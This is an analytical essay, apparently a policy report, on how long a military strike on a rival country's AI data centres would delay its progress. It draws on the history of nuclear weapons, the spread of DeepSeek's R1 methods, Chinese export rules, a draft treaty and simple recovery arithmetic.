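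The designers used computer programs of up to a million lines to predict how a weapon would behave. They told the interviewers that these programs accounted for 95 per cent of the physics at best, and sometimes only half. A prediction within 25 per cent of the measured energy of an explosion counted as pretty good. Designers filled the gap with judgement, learned over years of working beside senior colleagues and comparing predictions with tests. A newcomer with the right background took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and gave up. One interviewee estimated that the whole country had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

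The history of nuclear weapons supports the same conclusion. When the physicist John Manley planned the Los Alamos laboratory in 1942, he allowed for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, because practical tasks that the physicists had thought simple proved difficult. Later programmes knew that a bomb would work, and some had much more help than that, but by MacKenzie's dates, none was quicker than the first.

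| Country | Work began | First test | Help with the design from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | A detailed description from the spy Klaus Fuchs |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | None known |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | Shredded but legible notes left by Soviet advisers |

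The Soviet and British cases are the most informative because both teams tried to copy the American bomb. The Soviet team had Fuchs's description, but its leader, Yuli Khariton, said that his staff still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. The British had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos. They wrote a manual from memory, hoping to spare their colleagues the work, but it didn't, and the British programme took five years and ended with a different design.

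MacKenzie and Spinardi drew their best-known claim from this. If countries stopped designing and making nuclear weapons for long enough, perhaps two generations, the people with the skill would die without passing it on. Anyone who later wanted a bomb would have the documents but would have to relearn the craft, largely by trial and error. The world would then have "uninvented" nuclear weapons in a sense they call important but qualified. They were blunter that summer in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, where they called the belief that nobody can uninvent the bomb "largely wrong".

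### Objections to "uninvention"

MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves raise the objection that their interviewees had a motive to stress the need for human judgement, since many were resisting a ban on nuclear tests and their jobs depended on the work. They reply that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgement, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to put more trust in the programs.

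The dates in the table are also hard to interpret. Each country had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium as well as design a bomb, and MacKenzie accepts that nobody can tell how long design alone would have taken. Some of the delay that looks like a lack of skill may have been due to a shortage of material. Similarly, an AI developer's slow recovery from a strike could be due to a shortage of either experts or chips.

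Other facts count against the thesis more directly. Every country after the United States seems to have succeeded in its first nuclear test, which would be surprising if the necessary skill were confined to a few laboratories. Four countries followed the United States in moving from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb, and three of them did so faster than it had.

A country that starts again also has advantages that the inventors lacked. It knows that a nuclear weapon can be built, which was a large part of what other governments learned in 1945, and it can borrow skills from related fields such as nuclear power. It can also buy machines that do what early teams did by hand, although this seems to help less than one might expect. Iraq bought a lot of specialised equipment in the 1980s but still had no workable design in 1991. MacKenzie blames a shortage of skilled people, though Iraq had other problems,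 including the loss of its reactor in 1981.

The experience of the United States after it stopped nuclear testing offers a partial check. Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing* reports that in 2005 Linton Brooks, then head of the agency that runs the weapons laboratories, said one bus could carry all the remaining staff who had taken a weapon from concept to service. That sounds like the decay MacKenzie and Spinardi predicted. But the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* describes how the laboratories used supercomputers and experiments short of a nuclear explosion to recruit and train a new generation. A state that values a skill will pay to preserve it, even without the full-scale practice that once taught it. Uninvention therefore requires that the state stop valuing the skill or that someone else prevent the state from preserving it.

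Later writers on disarmament have drawn a similar lesson. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that a country would have to dismantle a whole system of materials, skills, institutions and beliefs to make disarmament hard to reverse. The loss of tacit knowledge is one part of that wider dismantling.

### Could AI know-how decay?

No one seems to have interviewed AI researchers about tacit skill as carefully as MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed bomb designers. The limited evidence suggests that frontier training also needs tacit skill, but that this skill spreads more easily than skill in bomb design and can be rebuilt faster if lost.

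In 2022 Meta released a language model called OPT along with its engineers' logbook, which gave outsiders an unusually good view of the work. Hardware failures alone forced at least 35 manual restarts in about two months. When the training became unstable, the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and changed the settings, relying a good deal on judgement. So part of the craft was tacit, but the engineers wrote some of it down in the logbook, which anyone can now read.

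Lohn distinguishes "tacit knowledge for training" from the algorithms and weights that China might also want to acquire. Recruiting researchers is the obvious way to get this knowledge. Chinese programmes such as Thousand Talents offer researchers incentives to move, and Lohn says the Chinese authorities have also used coercion.

Within the United States, people carry the skill from firm to firm when they change jobs. A group of former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. They had to write their own code and train their own models, and within about two years they had a commercial product. Lohn now names Anthropic, OpenAI and Alphabet as the three American leaders. Anthropic's case is only roughly comparable to that of Britain's twenty-odd Los Alamos veterans, because Anthropic could raise billions of dollars and rent existing chips. Still, it suggests that a fairly small group of experienced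 people can rebuild a frontier programme in a few years if they can get the hardware.

AI researchers can also learn faster. A bomb designer might see only a few tests in a career, and each explosion destroyed the nearest instruments. An AI researcher can train a small model in an afternoon and measure its performance. A team that lost its giant data centre could keep practising on its remaining chips, but it couldn't practise running 100,000 chips together and would have to relearn that at a new site.

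For these reasons, a strike is very unlikely to cause uninvention. MacKenzie and Spinardi were considering a halt of about two generations, whereas even a slow replacement of a large data centre takes a few years. A shorter interruption could still do some damage. During a three-year pause in American nuclear testing that began in 1958, some senior staff left the laboratories, and those who remained came to trust their programs too much. A later test showed that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected the weapons. Similarly, AI researchers with no chips to work on would probably take jobs elsewhere, perhaps abroad. If they did go abroad, the struck country would lose their skills, though the skills themselves would survive.

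Companies are also writing down more of their tacit knowledge. Lohn points out that firms reorganising their work around AI agents have to record procedures and institutional knowledge that used to exist only in people's heads, so that the agents can use them. Lohn worries that spies can then steal these files, but companies can also back them up, which would make the skills easier to recover after a strike or after the experts had left.

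The tacit knowledge that could seriously delay a recovery is probably in chipmaking. Lohn's example is the extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. Such a machine would be difficult to build even with stolen designs, and keeping it running takes decades of experience spread across teams of engineers. China could lose a data centre, keep every AI researcher it has and still be unable to make replacement chips, because it never had the skill to make them. This seriously weakens the claim that those who hold the knowledge have the means to rebuild, since a country may know how to train a model without knowing how to make the hardware.

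### Attacking the people instead

If knowledge survives because people carry it, an attacker might decide to target those people. Mueller lists AI researchers and even investors, as well as hardware and models, as possible targets of a preventive attack, and he includes assassination and coercive threats among the possible methods. Israel has already killed nuclear scientists in Iran.

Killing researchers would be a different policy from striking buildings, and the arguments for one do not carry over to the other. A planner who bombs a data centre at night can at least try to keep deaths low, but a campaign against researchers would aim to kill particular civilians. The legal and moral objections to it are therefore much stronger.

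Targeting people would also be unlikely to work. MacKenzie and Spinardi found that even bomb designers' judgement was communal, with senior colleagues reviewing every design and passing on what they knew, so the attacker would have to kill or frighten off enough people to break up whole teams. The United States had about fifty good bomb designers at the time of the interviews, while the leading AI companies employ thousands of people. Any survivors would still have the papers, the code and the weights.

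A government can deprive a rival of tacit knowledge without violence by hiring the people who have it. Lohn recommends that the United States use visas and university places to attract foreign researchers, and notes that the country has a good record of keeping them. A researcher who moves from Beijing to California takes the skill out of China and brings it to the United States, which neither bombing nor assassination could do.

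## How open publication spreads AI advances

If an attacker destroyed most of a country's AI data centres, the country's researchers could still read every new AI paper, including those from the attacking country. The third premise of the knowledge-diffusion argument, that people outside the data centre also hold the knowledge, rests largely on this access to published research. How well the premise holds depends on how advances pass between developers.

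### Six routes between developers

| Route | What it carries | What it leaves out | Could an attacking state close it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | The method, often with equations | Training data, most failed experiments, tacit skill | Only for its own researchers' future papers |
| Released code | Working tools for training or running models | Usually the data and the full recipe | Only for its own developers' future releases |
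| Open weights | A finished model that anyone can run and modify | How to train the next one | Not once people have downloaded them |
| Distillation | Much of a model's behaviour on the questions asked | The weights and the training method | Partly, by cutting off access to its models |
| Movement of staff | Tacit skill and a memory of what failed | Files and chips | Partly, through visas and pay |
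| Theft | Anything in a file, including weights | Tacit skill | Partly, through better security |

None of the six brings a struck country many chips, although thieves and smugglers can bring some.

Anyone who downloads a model's open weights can run and adapt the model, but cannot tell from the file how the developer made it, so open weights spread less knowledge than one might assume. They would still help a developer whose data centres were struck. If the company lost all its own copies, it could recover the model from someone who had downloaded it. Just Security observes that such models spread in ways far harder to contain than physical supply chains.

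Distillation can cheaply improve an existing model, but it cannot replace the bulk of a training run. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to send its models more than 16 million queries. Even at 5,000 tokens for each query and its answer, that comes to only 80 billion tokens, about half a per cent of what DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. CNAS says distillation lets Chinese developers make gains at a speed and scale that would otherwise be impossible.

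American developers are trying to stop others from copying their models through distillation. Lohn reports that Anthropic's leaked code included a routine meant to poison models trained to copy its product. He adds that nobody is sure whether American law forbids distillation, because it relies on ordinary use of a model. In a war, an American government could order its companies to block every suspicious account, though customers in other countries might still pass on the models' outputs.

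People carry the tacit knowledge that papers omit, but China may depend less on returning emigrants for it than Americans tend to assume. In 2025, Hoover Institution researchers traced the careers of about 200 people who had written DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China.

In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers to benefit China. The stolen files described hardware and the software that manages it, not a model. Lohn thinks the motive for stealing models is growing because some of the strongest are no longer on general sale. When he testified in April, China could not buy access to Anthropic's Mythos to test it and would have had to steal it to learn what it could do.

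### What DeepSeek disclosed and what it kept back

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a general-purpose model called V3 in December 2024 and a "reasoning" model called R1 the following month. It published so much about both that they are a good test of how far an advance can spread through publication.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for each token. It gives the equations for the design and explains how DeepSeek spread work evenly across the model's parts and saved time and memory by doing much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers. Training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, this cost $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and trial runs.

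DeepSeek's V3 was efficient but still followed the usual scaling laws, so that price did not prove, as some people thought, that clever methods had made large amounts of compute unnecessary. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimated V3's training compute using standard formulas that relate a model's size and training data to the compute it needs. The result was about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the number DeepSeek reported.

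R1 started from V3's base model. DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model wrote 16 answers to each question in mathematics, coding or logic, and a program checked whether each was correct. The training procedure then scored every answer against the others in its group:

advantage = (reward for this answer − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

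Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Subtracting the average (0.25) and dividing by the standard deviation (about 0.43) gives each right answer a score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The procedure then adjusts the model's weights to make the right answers more likely, and moves on to more questions. After 10,400 such steps, the model's accuracy on a hard American mathematics competition had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek used no human-written examples of reasoning in this stage.

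The answers from this first version, R1-Zero, were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make a usable product, DeepSeek added a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, another round of reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples, and a final round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness.

DeepSeek gave away the weights of R1 and of several smaller models distilled from it. The *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that the company shared more than usual about its training, but not the training data. The first version of the R1 paper also left out many of the settings. DeepSeek supplied them in an expanded version, which *Nature* published in September 2025. That version also reported that R1 took about 147,000 GPU-hours to train, at a cost of $294,000 on top of the cost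 of training V3.

### Who reproduced R1, and at what cost

On 24 January 2025, four days after DeepSeek released its R1 model and a paper describing how it was trained, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, reported reproducing the result on a small scale. The group had used the same kind of training to teach a model with 3 billion weights to check its own work in a simple number game. The compute cost less than $30.

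Matching DeepSeek's scores was harder. In March a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University reported that a model with 32 billion weights, trained with the published method, scored 30% on the competition problems. DeepSeek had reached 47% with a model of the same size. The team complained that DeepSeek had concealed key details. It found its own fixes, reached 50%, and published the fixes with its code and data eight weeks after R1 came out.

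The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) covers many such efforts. One of them, DeepCoder, produced a programming model in April that roughly matched OpenAI's o3-mini on coding tests. Training took two and a half weeks on 32 H100s, which would cost about $27,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, set out to rebuild the whole recipe in public. In late May it finished the first of three planned stages, reproducing a small distilled model.

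So anyone with a modest budget could learn the method from the paper, and a competent team needed perhaps two months to work out the details that DeepSeek withheld. That is strong evidence for the third premise. But these groups all worked with models of 32 billion weights or fewer, and all started from a model that another company had trained and released. The $30 experiment was cheap because it started from a model that Alibaba had already paid to train.

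After a strike, a country left with 512 chips like DeepSeek's could repeat the R1 stage in about 12 days if it had V3's weights, while retraining V3 would take about seven and a half months. Even that is not very long, and a country would probably have far more than 512 chips left. DeepSeek's cluster had about a thousandth of the compute that Epoch AI's figures imply China had at the end of 2025. An attacker could therefore hope only to delay much larger models, not to keep China from having models as good as V3 and R1.

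### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score and counts the months between an American model first reaching a given score and a Chinese model matching it. In January 2026 it reported that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. In October 2025 it used the same index to estimate that open-weight models were about three months behind the best models of any kind.

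The gap is smaller for open-weight models but doesn't disappear, even though the best of them are now Chinese, because Epoch's averages include a period when, as Lohn recalls, American companies led in open models too. Lohn estimated in April 2026 that Chinese models tend to be about half a year behind, which agrees with Epoch's average but is a rule of thumb rather than a measurement.

In July 2026 the gap seemed to narrow. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup backed by Alibaba, released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. Within a day it had displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a leaderboard for frontend coding, the first Chinese model to do so, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). That leaderboard is based on developers' blind preferences. *China* (2026), a briefing by the risk consultancy AKE Group, places K3 third among model families on broader composites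 of several benchmarks, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. These rankings cannot be converted into a gap in months, and they go out of date quickly.

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. A leading laboratory may have a much better model that it has not released, in which case the true gap is longer. Benchmarks can also make a follower seem closer than it is, because distillation is good at copying the kinds of answers that score well on them.

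### Why a short gap is hard to interpret

A rival can close a gap with the leader by using published research, by making the same discovery itself, or by training on the leader's outputs. A gap of a few months therefore does not necessarily show how long published knowledge takes to spread. R1 may have relied on all three methods to some degree.

OpenAI had introduced reasoning models in September 2024 with o1, four months before R1. It published little about how it trained o1. According to Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen (2025) in *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis from the research firm Rhodium Group, OpenAI did reveal that reinforcement learning could teach a model to reason step by step and that results improved when the model had more time to think. These disclosures did not explain how to build such a model, but every other laboratory could learn from them that the approach worked and was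 worth a large amount of compute.

DeepSeek already had much of what it needed for R1 when OpenAI announced o1. It had published its group-scoring method in February 2024, seven months earlier. On the day R1 came out, Moonshot released a paper on its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, which it had also trained by rewarding correct answers. Several groups were probably close to the idea already, and OpenAI's announcement encouraged them to pursue it. It is hard to believe that two Chinese companies copied a secret American method and finished on the same day.

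Distillation may also have helped, as OpenAI has alleged. The reasoning stage of R1-Zero did not need OpenAI's outputs, since a program could check the answers, and OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning partly to stop competitors from copying it. But DeepSeek acknowledged in the *Nature* version that some web pages in the training data for V3, the base model, contained answers written by OpenAI's models. V3 may therefore have learned from them indirectly, whether or not anyone intended it. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* argues that distillation alone cannot explain how close K3 is to the best American models, and credits Chinese talent and resources.

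The case for a strike depends heavily on how Chinese developers keep up with American ones. If they do it mainly by distilling American models, Washington can widen the gap without a strike by restricting access to those models. If they do it by reading American papers, American laboratories can stop publishing. But if they mostly make the discoveries themselves, neither measure would do much. A strike might then slow them more than the diffusion argument implies, because the experiments behind those discoveries require chips.

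The evidence from R1 suggests that independent work mattered most, but this is one case, and the leading developer had already announced that the idea worked.

### American laboratories publish less than they did

The strongest objection to the third premise is that the most valuable knowledge is no longer public. When OpenAI described GPT-3 in 2020, it gave the number of weights, the compute and the mix of training data. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, it gave none of these, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was waiting six months before publishing generative AI papers that it considered strategic. According to *Scientific American*, the developers of the leading American systems also keep their weights private.

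The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a Stanford-led team compiles, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The drop is only a rough guide to how much less rivals can learn from developers' disclosures, because the team changed some of its criteria and the index covers much besides training methods.

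Rivals can eventually work out an idea that a laboratory keeps secret, as o1 showed, but they have to rediscover the details by experiment. A developer with plenty of chips can try dozens of variations at once, while one with few chips must choose carefully and wait. Secrecy and a strike would therefore reinforce each other, because a country that had lost data centres would have less compute for rediscovering what the leading laboratories had not published.

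A developer that knows a method still needs the compute to use it. Goujon and colleagues report that DeepSeek called its limited access to GPUs a significant obstacle. They regard better algorithms as a complement to compute, and expected companies with more chips to adopt DeepSeek's techniques and build larger models with them.

This follows from the formula for effective compute. If researchers in two countries read the same papers, the countries have roughly the same algorithmic efficiency, so the ratio of their effective compute is roughly the ratio of their chips. If one country loses nine-tenths of its chips and its rival loses none, its effective compute relative to the rival's falls to about a tenth of what it was, however many papers they share. Its models can still improve in absolute terms.

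Diffusion is therefore a better argument against a strike meant to keep a rival below a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to design a weapon, than against one meant to preserve a lead. Each published improvement reduces the number of chips needed to reach the fixed level, but it does not necessarily shrink the lead.

### China's policy on open release

Many methods and most of the leading open-weight models now come from China, so Chinese government policy affects how much everyone else can learn. In 2026 the government encouraged openness while preparing to limit it.

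On 17 July, the day after K3 appeared, President Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". Yet The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reports that officials had recently met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026). Moonshot still uploaded K3's full weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials did not consider the release an unacceptable risk, since the government could have stopped it.

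One reason to tolerate such releases is China's shortage of chips. Scientific American reports that demand for K3 had overwhelmed Moonshot's computing capacity, and that releasing the weights would let other organisations run the model on their own machines. The release would also make Chinese AI somewhat harder to disable by bombing, because companies in Singapore or Brazil could keep running K3 even if every data centre in China stopped working, although that would do little for research on its successor.

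On 16 October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Chan (2026), in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, reports that the draft could restrict exports of models with 2 trillion or more weights, or with certain world-leading capabilities. K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed that size. The draft would also ban the export of core technology from models trained on sensitive national data.

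The proposed controls have broad exemptions. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) confirms that the controls would not cover technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers. This suggests Beijing accepts that it cannot take back what is already public.

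Chinese AI companies now have to register before releasing new models openly or licensing them overseas, which gives the government a chance to refuse. On 22 October, an account linked to the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed this registration (ChinaTechNews, *China won’t stop its AI from going global*, 2026). The same account said that AI companies can carry on commercialising "as usual" (Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026), and they may well do so. Public consultation closed on 15 November, and no final rules had appeared by early December.

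Under a policy published on 3 December, DeepSeek will approve online service and open-weight release separately, so a model safe enough to offer through its website may not be safe enough to release for download. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) says the company will compare each candidate with the strongest model already available to download, as well as with leading closed models. This is a sensible way to test how much a release would add to what is already public.

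These rules govern what leaves China and don't limit what Chinese researchers can read, which is what would matter to them after a strike.

### Restricting research as well as compute

An attacker who wanted a lasting setback, not just a delay, would have to deal with the spread of ideas. Every published improvement in efficiency would let the struck country do more with its surviving chips and make its projects harder to find. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Barnett and Scher (2025) observe that states can probably see and sabotage one another's AI projects today because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change.

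A government could stop its own laboratories from publishing, but it would not control those in Europe, Canada or the rival country. A halt in publication can also reveal information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing work on nuclear fission, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb programme.

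MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and Abeyta, November 2025), would restrict both compute and research. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to register it and accept monitoring. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* estimates that DeepSeek-V3, now two years old, took about 2.9 × 10^24 operations to train, so the treaty would have forbidden it.

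The draft treaty restricts research because a cap on compute weakens as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, after three years a training run at the legal limit would achieve what takes eight times that much compute today. Members would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, such as work on training large models across scattered chips. They would check compliance partly by interviewing researchers and protecting whistle-blowers.

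The draft acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, and that new methods of developing AI could make it less effective. Verification is also a serious difficulty. Inspectors can count chips and measure a building's power supply, but the Berkeley group's experiment cost $30, and someone with 15 H100s could run many like it without registering anything. The treaty would probably be better at stopping publication and large collaborations than at stopping individuals from having ideas. That might be enough, since a researcher who cannot publish, recruit or test an idea at scale will not advance the field very fast.

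Critics can also object that dangerous research is hard to separate from useful research. A technique that makes training cheaper helps a hospital build a diagnostic tool as much as it helps a laboratory build superintelligence, and some research on making AI safe also makes it more capable. Whoever decided what could be published would have great power over science, and a government might use a ban on publication to hide its own forbidden work.

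Constitutional protection of speech in the United States would be a further obstacle to such a treaty. In 1979 the government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, then dropped the case when other publications printed similar material. AI research is much more widely dispersed than bomb design was, and thousands of people already understand the methods a treaty would try to contain.

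Barnett and Scher accept that a halt would be hard to implement and would delay AI's benefits, but they think the alternatives carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. The draft has a more immediate drawback for a government that only wants to stay ahead of China, because it would stop American progress too. It also requires China as a founding member, and China would be much less likely to join after an attack on its data centres.

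## How long the delay would last

A treaty could restrict a rival's research for as long as its members kept to it. A strike happens once, and the struck country can start rebuilding the next day. How quickly it recovers depends mainly on how fast the two factors in the earlier formula grow:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Physical compute at the frontier has been growing three- to fourfold a year. The trend for the most notable models is fourfold, and the growth of the world's largest data centre works out at 3.3 times a year. Most of that growth is American. China's rate doesn't seem to have been measured, but export controls have probably kept it lower.

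Efficiency is harder to measure, because researchers have to infer it from how much compute models of different ages needed to reach the same score. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so efficiency grew about 2.8 times a year. The paper's range for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to yearly growth of 1.8 to 5.3 times. The pace has probably risen since. METR, a research group that tests what AI models can do, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic, a leading developer, was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

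Tripling every year is therefore a reasonable round figure for both factors, at least for a country at the frontier.

### A strike that destroys 90% of a rival's compute

Suppose a rival country's compute triples every year and a strike destroys 90% of it. The country had a tenth as much compute about 2.1 years before the strike (ln 10 ÷ ln 3), so the strike undoes about 2.1 years of growth.

It doesn't follow that recovery takes 2.1 years. If the chips that the country had already planned to install keep arriving, it adds twice its old total in the first year alone. Counting the total before the strike as 1, its compute t years later is:

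compute = 3^t − 0.9

The country is back to its pre-strike level of 1 unit when 3^t reaches 1.9, after about seven months. After a year it has 2.1 units, 70% of the 3 it would have had without the strike. It would otherwise have reached 2.1 units about four months earlier, so that is the remaining lag. After two years the lag is about five weeks.

Better algorithms shorten the delay further. If algorithmic efficiency also keeps tripling, effective compute returns to its old level in just under five months, and the lag after a year is about two months.

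If no new chips arrive, the country has to recover entirely through better algorithms. Its effective compute after t years is 0.1 × 3^t, which takes 2.1 years to return to the pre-strike level of 1. The knowledge-diffusion argument predicts this recovery. But without the strike, effective compute would have grown ninefold a year, or a hundredfold over the same 2.1 years. An attacker that started level with the country and kept growing at the old rates would by then have a hundred times as much effective compute.

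The next table varies the assumptions one at a time. It covers physical compute only.

| Assumptions | Time to regain the old level | Share of planned compute after a year | Lag after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% destroyed, compute triples yearly, new chips arrive on schedule | 7 months | 70% | 4 months |
| As above, but 50% destroyed | 4 months | 83% | 2 months |
| As above, but 99% destroyed | 7.5 months | 67% | 4.4 months |
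| 90% destroyed, but compute only doubles yearly | 11 months | 55% | 10 months |
| 90% destroyed, and only half of the planned chips arrive | 11 months | 37% | 11 months |
| 90% destroyed, no chips for six months, then the old schedule | 11 months | 46% | 9 months |

How fast new chips arrive matters much more than how many old ones the attacker destroys. Destroying 99% of the chips instead of 90% would be very difficult and would add about two weeks to the lag. Halving the supply of new chips would nearly triple the lag, and if the supply stayed at half, the lag would never fall below about eight months. The share destroyed matters a lot only when there are no new chips. A 99% loss would then take 4.2 years to make up, compared with 2.1 years for a 90% loss.

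The slow-growth row, where compute doubles each year, may be the most relevant one for China. If export controls hold, China's compute would grow more slowly than that of the United States, so the same loss from a strike would delay China for longer.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

These calculations measure how fast a country can compute, not how good its models are. If a copy of its best model survives a strike and there are chips to run it on, that model is as good as it was before. The strike slows the country's progress from its current level of capability, rather than setting that level back 2.1 years.

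The schedule also leaves out any extra chips bought to replace the lost ones. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the wait for a purchase of tens of thousands of GPUs at very roughly half a year. Renting is faster, since a cloud customer can reserve enough compute to train a model like DeepSeek-V3 a few days or even hours in advance. A country that could replace everything it had lost within six months would by then have as much compute as if the strike had never happened. But a Chinese buyer after an American strike would be in a very different position, because these are peacetime waits for buyers whom suppliers are willing to serve, and the purchases are small compared with the loss of most of a country's chips.

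The formula also treats all chips as interchangeable. Fifty machine rooms with a thousand chips each can run experiments and answer queries well, but they are a poor substitute for 50,000 chips in one building for a single large training run. A country could regain its old number of chips and still lack a site big enough to train its next model.

### A model of strikes on compute

*Can the U.S. and China deny AI*, a 2026 modelling study, uses forecasts instead of round numbers. The model's target is the amount of effective compute a developer would need to train either a superhuman AI researcher or a superintelligence. Its forecast of the world's compute comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that predicts the course of AI development, and each country's share comes from public databases of computing clusters. China's share starts at about 14% and falls to 9% by the date of the strike,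 on the assumption that Washington will by then have partly closed off legal imports, smuggling and remote rental.

The AI Futures Project also supplies the part of the model that relates compute to algorithmic progress. The modeller then removes some of the compute and calculates how much later the country reaches the target.

There are three grades of attack:

| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Effect on the target date |
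|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Either 50–90% of existing compute, or chip production | Very little from the first; nearly ten times as much from the second, if it comes early |
| Medium | Both, once | A similar peak, but the attack stays effective at later dates |
| Maximal | Both, and then 90% of the new compute that comes online each month | Much the longest delay |

The small effect found for strikes on data centres alone is consistent with the worked example. More new compute is added each year than the year before, so even a 90% loss is soon made up.

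Hitting chip production works better because most of the compute a country will use in a few years does not exist yet. This advantage shrinks as the country nears its goal, since by then it has installed most of the chips it needs. The medium attack partly solves that problem because a country that has lost its existing chips depends on new ones again, so cutting off the supply still slows it down.

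The result for chip production is of limited use to Washington, though. American developers depend on the same Taiwanese supplier as almost everyone else, so the United States could not cut the world's output of AI chips without crippling its own AI industry. It could attack only China's domestic production, which is small, and export controls already restrict the chips China imports.

### Pooling the chips that survive

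In the model, the struck government can give its leading developer nine-tenths of the surviving compute and of all compute built later, and the developer uses its whole share for research and training. This reallocation nearly eliminates the delay from the medium attack.

A hypothetical case shows how pooling compute can offset much of the damage from a strike. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and its leading developer has 20 of them. Under the model's assumptions, the developer spends 37% of its compute on customers, which leaves 12.6 units for research. A strike then destroys 90% of the country's compute, leaving 10 units. The government gives nine of them to the developer, which stops serving customers. The developer's research compute falls from 12.6 units to nine, a loss of 29%, although the country has lost 90% of its compute. If the developer had started with only 10 units,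 it would have more research compute after the strike than before.

In the model, some of the lighter attacks speed up the rival's leading project. A blockade could also speed it up if it frightened the rival government into pooling its chips, even though it destroyed none of them.

However, the size of the offset depends on what the government would have done if nobody had attacked. The fears that might lead one state to strike, above all that superintelligence is close, might also lead the other to pool its compute in advance. A state that had already done so would have no other compute to add after the attack, so a strike that destroyed 90% of its compute would reduce its leading project's compute by the full 90%. In the model, pooling also happens in the same month as the attack. That is very quick for a government that would have to seize chips of different makes from hundreds of owners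 and get them working on one project, possibly during a war.

### One to five years, or at most three

The study's summary describes attacks on compute as a "1-5 year delay". Later, it gives three years as the longest delay in any of its scenarios. The two figures are compatible because the three-year maximum applies only to attacks in the last year before the target country would have built superintelligence. Earlier attacks can cause longer delays, especially if they stop chip production before the country has acquired most of its chips.

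The modeller also reported a run in which the leading developer lost 90% of its present and future compute and the chip supply was also attacked. In this scenario, an early attack delayed superintelligence by about 7.5 years, but the delay fell towards six months as the attack came closer to when training would have finished.

A government is least likely to order an attack years in advance, when it would work best, because it would have little evidence that the rival was close to anything dangerous. By the time the evidence was convincing, the delay would be at the short end of the range, somewhere between six months and three years, and the modeller expects that even then the attacker would need to hit several dozen targets.

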